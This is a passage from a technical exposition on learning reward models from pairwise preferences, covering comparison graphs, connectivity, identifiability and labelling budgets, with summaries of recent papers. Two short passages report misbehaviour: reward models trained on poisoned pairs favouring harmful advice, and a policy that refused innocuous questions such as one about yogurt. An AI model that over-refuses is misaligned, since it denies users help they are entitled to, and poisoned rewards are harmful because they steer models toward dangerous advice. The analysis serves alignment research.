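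A neural network can generalise between responses because they share features, which link them even when no chain of comparisons does. But gaps in the data still matter, because the comparisons determine the reward only in the feature directions along which compared responses differ.

### How features link responses

Take the earlier reward based on the number of worked examples, $x_1$, and add a second feature, the length in pages, $x_2$:

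$$r=w_1x_1+w_2x_2.$$

As before, A has two examples, B has one and 75% of judges prefer A. If A fills two pages and B fills one, these votes determine only the sum, $w_1+w_2=1.10$. On a different prompt, C and D both fill one page, but C has two examples and D has one. If 60% of judges prefer C, then $w_1=0.41$, and the sum gives $w_2=0.69$. The two pairs together determine both weights, even though they have no response in common. The model can now score E, a three-page answer to the first prompt with one example, and predicts that 57% of judges will prefer it to A.

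Without the votes on C and D, many pairs of weights fit equally well:

| $w_1$ (examples) | $w_2$ (pages) | A beats B | E beats A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 75% | 50% |
| 0 | 1.10 | 75% | 75% |

More votes on A and B would not help, and neither would more prompts if every longer answer had one extra example for each extra page.

Let $\Phi$ be a matrix with one row of features per response. The likelihood depends on the weights $w$ only through $B\Phi w$, so changing the weights by $v$ leaves the likelihood unchanged exactly when $B\Phi v=0$. For a tabular reward, $\Phi$ is the identity matrix and this is the earlier condition $Bs=0$. With $d$ features, the weights are unique if the feature differences of the compared pairs span all $d$ dimensions. That takes at least $d$ comparisons, however many responses there are. A feature that has the same value for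 both responses in every compared pair, such as the language of the prompt, cancels out of the likelihood, as does a constant added to every reward for a prompt.

Ford's condition also has a counterpart, under which the best weights are finite if every change to them that makes some votes more probable makes others less probable. For example, a vote for the longer answer on one prompt and a vote for the shorter answer on another can together have the same effect as a split vote.

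### Fewer comparisons than responses

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, give a theoretical guarantee for this situation. They assume that a fixed embedding turns each prompt and response into $d$ numbers, and that the true reward is a smooth function of these numbers. A simple neural network then learns the reward from $n$ comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. If training gets close enough to the best fit, the KL divergence between the true and predicted win rates, capped to keep it finite, is at most of order

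$$n^{-\frac{(1+a)s}{(1+a)s+d}},$$

apart from logarithmic factors and the depth of the network. Here $s$ measures how smooth the win rates are, and $a$ is another regularity constant. The number of responses does not appear, so having more responses than comparisons is no obstacle.

The bound depends on the number of features, which makes the guarantee weak. With $s=2$ and $a=1$, doubling the comparisons lowers the bound by 37% if there are two features, but by only 0.1% if there are 2,048. The theorem shows that learning is possible in principle, but it doesn't explain why reward models learn as fast as they do. The reason is presumably that preferences depend mainly on a few directions in the embedding. The guarantee also covers only pairs that resemble the training pairs.

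In a corollary, the error in a reward difference contains the factor $1/(p(1-p))$, as in the earlier variance formula. The factor is largest for lopsided pairs, so Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses with similar rewards.

The researchers did more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They used existing reward models as annotators, with error rates from 5% to 38%. To test a learned reward, they used it to choose the best of 500 responses and scored the choice with the annotating model.

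One alternative to Bradley–Terry labelled each response a winner or a loser, ignoring which response it was paired with, and trained an ordinary classifier to predict the label. The classifier generally did better than Bradley–Terry, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Discarding the comparison graph did little harm here, probably because opponents were random draws from the same language model, so a win was informative even if the opponent was unknown. If some responses faced much stronger opponents than others, the classifier would treat a narrow loss to an excellent answer like a loss to a poor one.

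The researchers also had the annotating model compare answers to different prompts, which improved the learned rewards. The gain was largest when the two answers to a prompt were similar in quality. When each pair consisted of the two middle-ranked answers out of ten, same-prompt comparisons often failed to produce a useful reward model. Comparing across prompts made little difference when the pairs were the best and worst of the ten. Randomly picked pairs had about as small a gap in reward as the middle-ranked pairs.

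This is compatible with the advice to compare responses with similar rewards, because two responses can differ in many features and still have similar rewards. Comparing such pairs avoids lopsided votes and still provides information about many weights, whereas comparing near-copies provides almost none.

The cross-prompt result may not hold for human annotators, who might find it hard to say whether a poem is better than an answer about tax. Also, if the simulated annotators learned from within-prompt comparisons, as reward models usually do, the differences between their scores for responses to different prompts include constants that their training data did not determine.

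### The connectivity degree

Pukdee and colleagues measure how well a set of comparisons constrains any class of reward functions $\mathcal H$. Their connectivity degree is

$$\lambda_{\text{conn}}=\inf_{f,g\in\mathcal H}\frac{\mathbb E_{\text{compared pairs}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test}}(f-g)}.$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ are two rewards the model could represent, and $\Delta f$ is the difference in $f$ between the two responses in a pair. The numerator measures how much the two rewards disagree on compared pairs. The denominator measures how much they disagree on test responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards doesn't change it. $\lambda_{\text{conn}}$ is zero if two rewards can agree on every compared pair and still disagree on the test responses.

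For a tabular reward tested equally on all $m$ responses, $\lambda_{\text{conn}}$ is $m$ times the Laplacian's spectral gap, divided by the number of comparisons. For the earlier ten-response graphs, it is 2.2 (complete), 1.1 (star), 0.14 (barbell) and 0.11 (path).

For a linear reward, let $\Sigma_P$ be the average of $\delta\delta^{\top}$ over compared pairs, where $\delta$ is the difference between the two feature vectors, and let $\Sigma_Q$ be the covariance of the features among test responses to the same prompt. Then

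$$\lambda_{\text{conn}}=\min_{w\neq0}\frac{w^{\top}\Sigma_P\,w}{w^{\top}\Sigma_Q\,w},$$

which is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_Q^{-1/2}\Sigma_P\Sigma_Q^{-1/2}$.

In the two-feature case, suppose that the number of examples and the number of pages vary independently among test responses, each with a variance of 1. Some training pairs differ by one example and one page, like A and B, and the rest differ by only one example, like C and D.

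| Share of pairs like C and D | Connectivity degree |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.19 |

When pairs like C and D are rare, they act like the bridge in a barbell graph. They are the only evidence that separates the value of an example from the value of a page, so any error in them affects every prediction that depends on the distinction.

The connectivity degree enters a bound on the error. If the true reward belongs to $\mathcal H$ and all rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ (here $\delta$ is a probability, not a feature difference),

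$$\mathbb E_{\text{test pairs}}\big[(\Delta\hat r-\Delta r^*)^2\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\lambda_{\text{conn}}\,c_B}\left(\mathfrak R+M_B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R$ measures how well the reward class can fit random labels, $M_B$ is the largest possible loss on one comparison, and $c_B$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the allowed range of reward differences. In the proof, a nearly optimal loss implies small errors on compared pairs because the loss curves upward. Dividing these errors by $\lambda_{\text{conn}}$ then bounds the errors on test pairs.

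The bound is better suited to comparing datasets than to predicting actual errors, because $1/c_B$ is about 60,000 if reward differences can reach 11. Even a small error can put two responses in the wrong order if it is larger than the true difference between their rewards. Accuracy therefore depends on the size of the true reward differences (the margin) as well as on connectivity.

### Connectivity in experiments

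In an experiment with 16 synthetic items and a two-layer network, Pukdee and colleagues varied how they chose the rejected responses. They sampled each item with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha r^*}$, where $r^*$ is the item's reward. A negative $\alpha$ favours poor responses, which are easy to reject, and a positive $\alpha$ favours good ones, which are hard.

| $\alpha$ | Connectivity degree |
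|---|---|
| −16 | 0.03 |
| −4 | 0.96 |
| −0.5 | 3.97 |
| 0 | 3.28 |
| 4 | 0.49 |
| 16 | 0.006 |

Both extremes had low connectivity and low accuracy. High connectivity did not always bring high accuracy. This makes sense because the measure describes the worst direction in the reward class, which the true reward may not depend on.

The researchers had to sample the preferred responses in proportion to $e^{(\alpha+1)r^*}$ to keep the true reward the same throughout. At $\alpha=16$, both responses in a pair therefore come from the few best, and at $\alpha=-16$ both come from the few worst. The experiment shows the harm of comparing the same few responses repeatedly, but it does not test the common practice of pairing a good answer with a very bad one.

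The researchers also chose rejected responses to maximise connectivity. This improved accuracy when reward differences were large, but not when they were so small that the labels were nearly random.

On real data, they trained linear reward models on Llama 3.1 8B embeddings, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. They tested all the models on the same UltraFeedback pairs, which a strong reward model had relabelled.

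| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 0.0001) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Connectivity alone does not determine how the datasets rank by accuracy. SHP has the highest connectivity but the smallest margins, while UltraFeedback has somewhat lower connectivity and the largest margins. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF have large margins but low connectivity, which the researchers attribute to the datasets' emphasis on safety. The 0.8-point accuracy gap between these two is only about 1.2 standard errors, too small to rank them reliably.

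Four datasets are too few to separate these influences, and the datasets also differ in what their annotators valued. The connectivity values are also puzzling. Under the paper's definition for this test, training pairs with the same distribution as the test pairs have a connectivity degree of 1, but UltraFeedback's value is 0.0009, lower than SHP's. Sampling error seems unlikely to explain a thousandfold difference, so the calculation may not have adjusted fully for the test distribution.

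### Links that come from pretraining

Making the class of rewards more flexible can lower its connectivity degree but never raise it, because a larger class has more pairs of functions that might agree on the training data and differ elsewhere. A network that could give every response an arbitrary score would have a connectivity degree of zero whenever the test included unseen responses. Large networks come close to this, so their success must depend on which of the many rewards that fit the data training tends to find.

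*Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) represents generalisation between responses with extra edges in the graph. Besides preference edges between compared responses, the graph has inductive-bias edges between responses whose rewards tend to vary together across the reward functions that fine-tuning could produce. Responses with similar meanings would usually have such an edge. The distance between two responses is the variance of their reward difference when inferred along the paths between them, much like effective resistance. A typical path leads from an unseen response to a similar one that someone judged, across a preference edge to the response it was compared with, and then to another unseen response.

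The researchers use this graph to compare the usual way of generating responses, which samples each one independently, with a tree, in which several responses share an opening and then branch. In theory, when the task is very diverse, trees give more certain rewards if the inductive-bias links are noisy, while independent responses do better if the links are precise. For less diverse tasks, the two designs have the same order of error. With 20,000 comparisons and a middling value of the diversity parameter, trees are better by a factor of about 1.4 in the noisy case and independent responses by about 2.5 in the precise one, according to the formulas and ignoring unknown constants.

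In experiments on conversation, school mathematics and dialogue summaries, GPT-4 labelled about 20,000 pairs of each kind for every task. Language models trained with the tree-based rewards won 74%, 63% and 58% of comparisons against models trained with the usual rewards, again with GPT-4 as judge. The gain is substantial but may not come from the graph. Two responses with a shared opening differ only in what follows, so a judge has less text to compare. Qiu and colleagues did not measure the inductive-bias edges, so their experiments can't show which of their theoretical cases applies.

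A small group of bad labels can also affect rewards far outside its own part of the graph. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained reward models on 1,000 pairs in which the preferred response gave harmful advice, in areas such as finance, medicine and home safety. The models then also scored harmful answers to general questions above harmless ones, although the training data contained no such comparisons. Models trained on a harmless control set did not.

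Pretraining can also add preferences that no judge expressed. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models rank the outputs of the language model they were built from slightly higher than other reward models do. The preference data also have an effect, since models trained on data from the Tulu project favoured Tulu's answers more than models trained on Skywork data did.

### Features can hide or reveal contradictions

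Whether comparisons contradict each other also depends on the reward model's features. Suppose three prompts each have one compared pair. On one prompt a detailed answer beats a friendly one, on another a friendly answer beats a short one, and on the third a short answer beats a detailed one. These are three isolated edges, so a tabular reward can fit them all. If a reward model represents each answer only by its style, the six responses merge into three vertices and the edges form a contradictory cycle. The earlier formula for the number of independent loops gives $3-6+3=0$ before the merger and $3-3+1=1$ after it.

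Merging responses can also hide a cycle. Dong and colleagues separate the loss that remains above the lowest possible level into two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as identical, and the agreement cost comes from contradictions among the responses that the model can still tell apart. If $\bar p$ is the true win rate, $\tilde p$ its average over all pairs that look the same to the model, and $\sigma(\Delta r)$ the reward's prediction, then

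$$\text{excess loss}=\mathbb E\big[D(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big]+\mathbb E\big[D(\tilde p\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r))\big],$$

where $D$ is again the KL divergence.

In their earlier example, A, B and C form a cycle in which each beats the next two-thirds of the time. Suppose the model's only feature is present in A and C but not in B. The model cannot distinguish A from C, and their results against B average to an even split. Equal scores fit these averages perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero. The embedding loss is 0.057 per comparison because the true win rates are not even. If another feature distinguishes all three responses, the embedding loss disappears, but the best scores are still equal, so the agreement cost becomes 0.057.

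As a representation becomes finer, the embedding loss falls and the lower bound on the agreement cost rises. Dong and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations and in data on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. They also report that the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

Cycles alone can't explain that last result. A model with finer features can always reproduce a coarser model's scores by not using the extra detail. So with unlimited data and unrestricted scores, finer features can't raise the lowest achievable total, which stays at 0.057 in the example. The observed increase probably comes from limits on the scores or from imperfect fitting. In practice, a coarser representation needs less data because it has fewer distinctions to support, but it predicts even splits where people have a real preference.

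Training doesn't necessarily find a good compromise. As a policy improves, it changes which responses appear in new comparisons. Dong and colleagues prove that this shift can increase either the embedding error or the frequency of cycles. In their model of repeated updates, the process settles only when all the responses the policy still produces have equal reward, so the reward no longer ranks them.

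### Accurate reward models that disagree

If the training pairs leave some feature directions undetermined, reward models can be equally accurate on similar pairs and still disagree about other responses. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, tested for this by training ten output layers on the same features from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using the same roughly 50,000 preference pairs. On every part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the median variance of the ten scores for a single response was above 3. The score differences between preferred and rejected responses also varied substantially, so arbitrary constants in the scores cannot fully explain the disagreement.

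The example with two features suggests how this can happen. Gradient descent changes the weights only in directions in which the responses within training pairs differ. Each output layer keeps its random starting value in every other direction. But nine of the ten layers trained for only half a pass through the data, so they may also have differed in directions where more training would have made them agree.

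Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested reward models on responses further from ordinary training data. They gave ten models, nine of them from the top 20 on RewardBench, a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer, about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. The rankings differed markedly, even between models from the same developer. The models also tended to overvalue common tokens, a bias that may come from pretraining.

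Neither study isolates the effect of missing comparisons far from the training data. The models that Christian and colleagues tested differ in training data and base model, as well as in what their comparisons left undetermined. Banerjee and colleagues trained their output layers on the same data and features, but tested them on fairly ordinary responses. Together, the studies make it unsafe to assume that reward models with similar benchmark scores are interchangeable.

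Accuracy can also fall sharply on unfamiliar preferences. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 reward models on prompts that call for different styles of answer. The best model ordered 70% of pairs correctly and picked the best of several responses 49% of the time. Accuracy measures only whether responses are in the right order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model can rank every response correctly but give them such similar scores that the policy improves arbitrarily slowly.

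Optimisation makes disagreement more serious because it favours responses with high scores, including those that are high by mistake. Banerjee and colleagues illustrate this with three options, the worst of which has the least certain reward. In their simulations, a policy that ignored this uncertainty did worse than choosing at random 39% of the time, while a policy that moved less towards options with uncertain rewards almost never did. This comparison assumes that the uncertainties are known and that errors for different responses are independent. Shared features violate the second assumption, since one wrong weight affects many responses. An ensemble with a shared base model also can't detect errors shared by all its members.

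*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a policy that ended up in such a region. When training gave harmlessness a high weight, the policy refused innocuous questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored these refusals positively, while another reward model scored them negatively. This may be because harmlessness data mostly contain refusals of dangerous requests, which provide evidence that refusing is good but little evidence about when it is bad.

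The two-feature example shows how large the effect on a policy can be. Suppose the data contain only pairs like A and B, and one reward model attributes A's win entirely to examples while another attributes it entirely to length. Both predict the votes equally well on the training pairs and on held-out pairs of that kind. But with $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that produces A and E equally often, the policy trained on one reward produces A about 59,000 times as often as E, and the policy trained on the other favours E by the same factor. Votes on A and E, or on any two answers that differ in length but not in the number of examples, would show which reward is closer to what people want.

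## Which pairs should be compared on a fixed labelling budget?

One hundred responses to one prompt form 4,950 possible pairs. A developer who can pay for a fixed number of votes has to decide which pairs to show the judges and how often. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume a tabular reward, independent votes and responses of nearly equal quality.

### Connecting the responses

A developer who chooses the pairs can connect 100 responses with 99 comparisons. Random pairs are less efficient because many join responses that other comparisons already link, while a few responses still have no comparison. The usual estimate is that connecting $n$ responses takes $\tfrac12 n\log n$ random pairs, or about 230 for 100 responses.

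*Topology of random simplicial complexes* (Kahle, 2013) gives a sharper form of this result, which goes back to Erdős and Rényi. If each pair enters the graph with probability $(\log n+c)/n$, the chance that the graph is connected approaches $e^{-e^{-c}}$ as $n$ grows. For 100 responses, this formula gives a chance of about 38% with 230 pairs and 95% with 375. Near this threshold, the graph almost always consists of one giant component and a few isolated responses, and it becomes connected when the last isolated response gets its first comparison.

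A developer can therefore avoid most of the waste by making sure that every response appears in at least one comparison. For example, they can arrange the responses in a random circle, compare each response with its two neighbours, and repeat this with two new random circles. One circle is enough to connect all the responses, and three give each response about six partners, for a total of about 300 pairs.

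### The cost of a standard error of 0.2

Connecting all the responses through comparisons makes their reward differences estimable, but it doesn't guarantee precise estimates. If the developer wants a standard error of at most 0.2 on every difference, the earlier variance formula requires an effective resistance of at most 0.01 between any two responses. This makes each estimate at least as precise as one from 100 direct votes on that pair.

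| Graph | Pairs | Votes per pair | Total votes | Independent loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 4,950 | 2 | 9,900 | 4,851 |
| Six random partners each | 300 | 42 | about 12,500 | 201 |
| Star around one reference response | 99 | 200 | 19,800 | 0 |
| Path | 99 | 9,900 | about 980,000 | 0 |

The figure for the random graph is calculated from the resistance between two typical distant responses, so the worst pair in a particular random graph may need slightly more votes.

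No design can do better than the complete graph. For $M$ votes on any connected graph of 100 responses, the average effective resistance over the votes is $99/M$, as the earlier calculation for held-out pairs implies. The worst pair can't be below the average, so keeping every pair at or below 0.01 requires at least 9,900 votes. The random graph needs about a quarter more votes than this minimum but uses only 6% of the pairs.

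### The cost of seeing contradictions

The star and the path have no loops, so they can't reveal a contradiction. The random graph has 201 independent loops and needs fewer labels than either.

About 20 of the loops in that graph are triangles, which are the easiest to inspect. The graph has to be much denser for every loop to be a sum of triangles. The earlier threshold for this, a share $p=\sqrt{1.5\log n/n}$ of all pairs, is 26% for 100 responses, or about 1,300 pairs. Kahle (2012), in *Sharp vanishing thresholds for cohomology of random flag complexes*, proved that the change is abrupt in large random graphs. Just below the threshold, there is almost always some loop that is not a sum of triangles.

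The last obstacles are compared pairs with no common opponent. Such a pair belongs to no triangle, so triangles can't account for a loop that passes through it. The expected number of these pairs is

$$\binom n2\,p\,(1-p^2)^{n-2},$$

which is still 1.2 with 1,300 pairs and falls to 0.03 with 1,600. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of triangles everywhere should therefore plan on about a third of all pairs. But this is necessary only for locating contradictions with triangles alone, because longer loops can also reveal that a contradiction exists.

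### Repeating a pair or adding a new one

If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, a repeated pair and a new pair are equally useful to label whenever they have the same effective resistance. Shah and colleagues weight each edge by its share of the comparisons, so repeated and new comparisons enter the same Laplacian. Adding $k$ comparisons to a pair with resistance $R$ lowers its resistance to $R/(1+kR)$. The next comparison is therefore most useful on the pair with the highest resistance, whether or not judges have already compared it.

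The choice matters more when the model is slightly wrong. Suppose each pair's true log odds differ from the difference in scores by an independent amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. A deviation of that size would turn an even split into a 57% preference. More votes on the same pair give a more precise estimate of its deviation but don't remove it, and only other routes between the responses can average it out. If every pair has the same number of votes, the deviations add a variance of $0.3^2$ times the effective resistance with one vote per pair.

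| Graph from the previous table | Error that repeats can't remove | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Six random partners each | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Star | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Path | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Labelling new pairs therefore protects the scores, but repeated votes on the same pairs make the deviations detectable. With one vote per pair, independent deviations are undetectable, because a vote with a randomly shifted win rate has the same distribution as a vote with the average win rate. The Pearson statistic, a standard measure of total misfit, would be about 1.6 standard deviations above its chance level with two votes on each of the 4,950 pairs, and about 9 above it with 42 votes on each of 300 pairs.

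A compromise is to compare each response with 20 random partners, which makes 1,000 pairs. With about 10,500 votes, the sampling error is 0.2 and the total standard error is 0.22. The misfit is then nearly 5 standard deviations above chance.

### Rankings against separate comparisons

The 36 comparisons implied by a ranking of nine responses are worth less than 36 independent votes. The Luce model described earlier, in which a judge repeatedly picks the best of the remaining responses, allows us to calculate how much less. When $m$ nearly equal responses remain, one choice adds $1/m^2$ to the information about each remaining pair, while a separate vote adds 1/4 to the information about one pair. Summing over all the choices in a ranking of $K$ responses gives the equivalent of

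$$2\Big(K-1-\frac12-\dots-\frac1K\Big)$$

independent votes, spread evenly over the pairs.

| Responses shown | Implied pairs | Ranking, fitted with the Luce model | Ranking, fitted as Bradley–Terry pairs | Favourite only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 1.8 |

The last three columns are measured in independent votes. Treating the 36 pairs as independent would make the standard errors too small by a factor of about 1.8. Picking only a favourite gives less information than two independent votes, no matter how many responses the judge reads.

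About 800 rankings of nine randomly chosen responses could replace the 9,900 votes on the complete graph. Judges would read 7,200 responses instead of 19,800, so rankings cost less if judges spend most of their time reading. Separate votes cost less if judges spend most of their time comparing, because sorting nine responses two at a time can take 19 comparisons.

Rankings also hide some errors. One person's ranking can't contain a cycle, so it doesn't show how consistently that person would judge the pairs separately, though rankings from different people can still reveal disagreement between them. A developer who uses rankings could still buy a few hundred separate comparisons, some of them repeated, to measure the judges' reliability.

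Judges could instead give each response a numerical rating. If they all use the same scale, the responses don't need to be linked by comparisons. Shah and colleagues prove that the best achievable error is of the same order for ratings as for comparisons, so the choice depends on how noisy a single rating is relative to a single vote on a pair.

### What optimal designs optimise

When the reward depends on features, the developer has to cover directions in feature space as well as links between responses. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the feature vectors of two responses, and $p$ the probability that the first wins. One vote on this pair adds

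$$p(1-p)\,\delta\delta^{\top}$$

to the information matrix $H$. Statisticians have several criteria for choosing votes that make $H$ large.

A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of $H$, which minimises the volume of the region of plausible feature weights. A G-optimal design minimises the largest value of $\delta^{\top}H^{-1}\delta$, the variance of the estimated reward difference, over all candidate pairs. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the two criteria give the same design in linear models if the votes can be divided in any proportion. The result carries over to pairs of nearly equal responses because $p(1-p)$ is about 1/4 for all of them.

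For a tabular reward, the D-optimal design maximises the weighted number of spanning trees in the comparison graph, where each spanning tree is a set of 99 pairs that connects all 100 responses. The G-optimal design minimises the largest effective resistance between any two responses. If the responses have nearly equal rewards and any pair can be compared, both designs spread the votes evenly across all pairs.

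When responses differ in quality, pairs with a large $\delta$ are often lopsided, which makes the factor $p(1-p)$ small. If there is one feature and the developer can choose any difference in it, the most informative pair is one in which the better response wins 92% of the time. More lopsided pairs produce too few upsets, while more even pairs differ too little in the feature.

Some annotators' votes are also more informative than others'. Liu and colleagues describe methods that choose the pair and the annotator together, using a model that multiplies every reward difference by annotator $j$'s reliability $\beta_j$. When an annotator is about equally likely to prefer either response, the information in a vote is proportional to $\beta_j^2$, so one vote from an annotator who is twice as reliable gives as much information as four votes from the less reliable one. Liu and colleagues also warn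 that optimal designs rely on a local approximation to the reward model, and that it is not well understood how good this approximation is for deep networks.

Finding an exact optimal design can take a lot of computation, so algorithms often add one comparison at a time. Adding $\delta\delta^{\top}$ to a matrix $V$ multiplies its determinant by $1+\delta^{\top}V^{-1}\delta$, so the greedy choice is the pair whose reward difference is currently least certain. For a tabular reward, this is essentially the pair with the largest effective resistance, so the greedy rule starts by adding comparisons across bottlenecks in the comparison graph.

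*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses this rule to choose comparisons in batches. Its algorithm collects unlabelled pairs of behaviours until labelling all of them would increase the determinant by a set factor. It then picks comparisons from these pairs greedily, allowing repeats, and stops when the determinant reaches the value that labelling every pair once would have given. For a fixed number of votes, the greedy choice achieves at least 63% of the best possible gain in the logarithm of the determinant.

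In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, with preferences computed from the true reward, the method performed best of the three versions tested and needed far fewer labels. The savings depend on the task. In the worst case, the number of labels needed to achieve the same order of regret is still proportional to the number of rounds.

### The cost of near-ties

D-optimal and G-optimal designs reduce the uncertainty in reward differences whether or not a pair's order is already clear. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this wastes labels if the goal is to predict every preference correctly. A pair's order is in doubt only if the confidence interval for its reward difference includes zero, whatever the interval's width.

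They measure the difficulty of a set of pairs by

$$\rho^*=\min_{\lambda}\max_{\delta}\frac{\delta^{\top}H(\lambda)^{-1}\delta}{(\delta^{\top}w)^2},$$

where $w$ contains the true feature weights, $\lambda$ is the share of votes that each pair gets, and $H(\lambda)$ is the average information per vote. The ratio is roughly the number of votes needed before the standard error of a reward difference is as small as the difference itself. G-optimal design has a similar numerator but no denominator, so it gives no extra weight to near-ties.

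Their main algorithm orders every pair correctly with a probability set in advance, and the leading term in its label count is proportional to $\rho^*$, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove a lower bound for any method with the same guarantee. If reward differences are at most 5, $\rho^*$ is at most 19 times the corresponding quantity in the lower bound. Because $w$ is unknown, the algorithm updates an estimate of it after each round and concentrates on pairs whose order is still unclear. At the end it collects a second set of labels on all the pairs chosen in these rounds, because the confidence bound requires that the choice of pairs not depend on the labels used in the final fit.

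The rule for choosing pairs can greatly affect how many labels are needed. Suppose $d$ unrelated pairs all have a reward difference of 1, except for one near-tie with a difference of $\epsilon$. A G-optimal rule divides the labels almost evenly and needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ of them. A simpler greedy rule by Zhao and Jun needs on the order of $d+1/\epsilon^2$, because it stops labelling a pair once its order is clear. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon=0.1$, these expressions give 10,000 and 200 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms.

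The greedy rule picks the pair with the largest confidence width minus estimated reward difference. Zhao and Jun tested it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, training only a linear output layer on features from Gemma 2 2B and requesting labels in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, it was consistently more accurate on held-out pairs than five other methods. D-optimal selection did well early but then improved slowly, while choosing the pairs closest to an even split started slowly but nearly caught up. When the trained rewards were used to choose the best of eight new responses, the greedy rule again did best on average, although some of the confidence intervals included zero.

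Comparing only near-ties can fail badly. In a synthetic test with 100 pairs, 40 were near-ties that differed from one another along only one shared direction. The method that always chose the pair closest to a tie used its labels on these, learned little about the other directions and did much worse than the other methods.

Ordering every pair correctly may also be the wrong goal. If the 100 responses have evenly spaced rewards covering a range of 1, neighbours differ by about 0.01. Separating each pair of neighbours by two standard errors would take about 15 million votes, yet swapping two neighbours would barely change the quality of a policy's answers. An even split may reflect labellers' limited attention instead of equal quality, in which case more votes of the same kind won't help. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the policy trained on it.

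### Choosing pairs for the trained policy

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose comparisons to improve the policy directly. They study DPO when a developer generates many responses cheaply and pays for labels on only some of the pairs. Their measure of success is the expected reward minus the KL penalty, $J(\pi)$. For $M$ labels, they prove that with high probability

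$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{C}{M}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma^{+}\big),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy, $\hat\pi$ the trained one and $C$ a constant. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how well the comparisons cover the policy's parameters, and $I$ describes how much an error in each parameter changes the policy's output. They prove a lower bound with the same trace, averaged over possible true parameters, so no method can improve on this dependence on the design by more than a constant factor.

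For one prompt and a tabular policy, the right-hand side has a simple form. Up to a constant, it equals

$$\sum_{i<j}\pi^*_i\,\pi^*_j\,R_{ij},$$

where $\pi^*_i$ is the probability that the best policy produces response $i$. This is half the average effective resistance between two responses drawn from that policy. A bottleneck between responses that the policy will never produce does little harm, while one between its two most likely responses does a lot.

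Suppose the best policy gives 10 of the 100 responses a probability of 9% each and splits the remaining 10% evenly among the other 90. The sum is smallest when $d_i$, the number of votes that involve response $i$, is proportional to $\sqrt{\pi^*_i(1-\pi^*_i)}$, using the earlier approximation $R_{ij}\approx 1/d_i+1/d_j$ for well-connected graphs. About 3,700 votes allocated this way give the policy the same average precision as 9,900 spread evenly. With those 3,700 votes, the standard error is 0.15 between two likely responses and 0.44 between two unlikely ones.

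Choosing responses in proportion to their probability would leave the sum about as large as spreading the votes evenly would, because the unlikely responses would get too few votes. In simulations by Han, Goyal and Ma, when pairs were drawn according to a very uneven reference policy, the trained policy improved little as the budget grew and did worse than with uniformly random pairs.

The best policy is unknown before labelling, so the design is calculated from the reference policy instead. The result is provably within a constant factor of optimal, and that factor depends on how far apart the parameters of the two policies are. In simulations, this design performed almost the same as one calculated from the best policy. The guarantee weakens if the KL penalty is small and training moves the policy a long way. A developer who collects labels in several rounds could recalculate the weights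 after each round.

They also tested the method on language models. With GPT-2 Large and film reviews, they used it in one experiment to choose which 175 of 1,000 prompts to label, and in another to choose which pair of eight responses to label for each of 175 prompts. In both experiments, the trained policies balanced reward and KL divergence better than policies trained on arbitrary choices. On Anthropic's data, they selected 50% or 60% of 160,800 existing pairs and used them to train Pythia 2.8B. GPT-4.1 preferred this model's answers more often than those of a model trained on an arbitrary selection of the same size.

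These results support choosing pairs carefully, but each prompt contributed only isolated pairs, so the experiments don't test how to link many responses to the same prompt through comparisons. Because the language-model tests included no competing design, such as D-optimal selection, they also don't show how much of the gain comes from targeting the policy.

### How best-of-N collection shrinks the graph

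Many pipelines choose pairs by quality instead. In best-of-$N$ collection, a developer samples $N$ responses, has a judge pick the best, and pairs it with a rejected response, either the worst or a random one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies how this affects the comparison graph.

Suppose each set of $N$ responses comes at random from the 100, the judge never errs, and the developer collects 9,900 pairs, each with a random rejected response.

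| $N$ | Pairs that include the best of the 100 | Expected pairs within the worse half |
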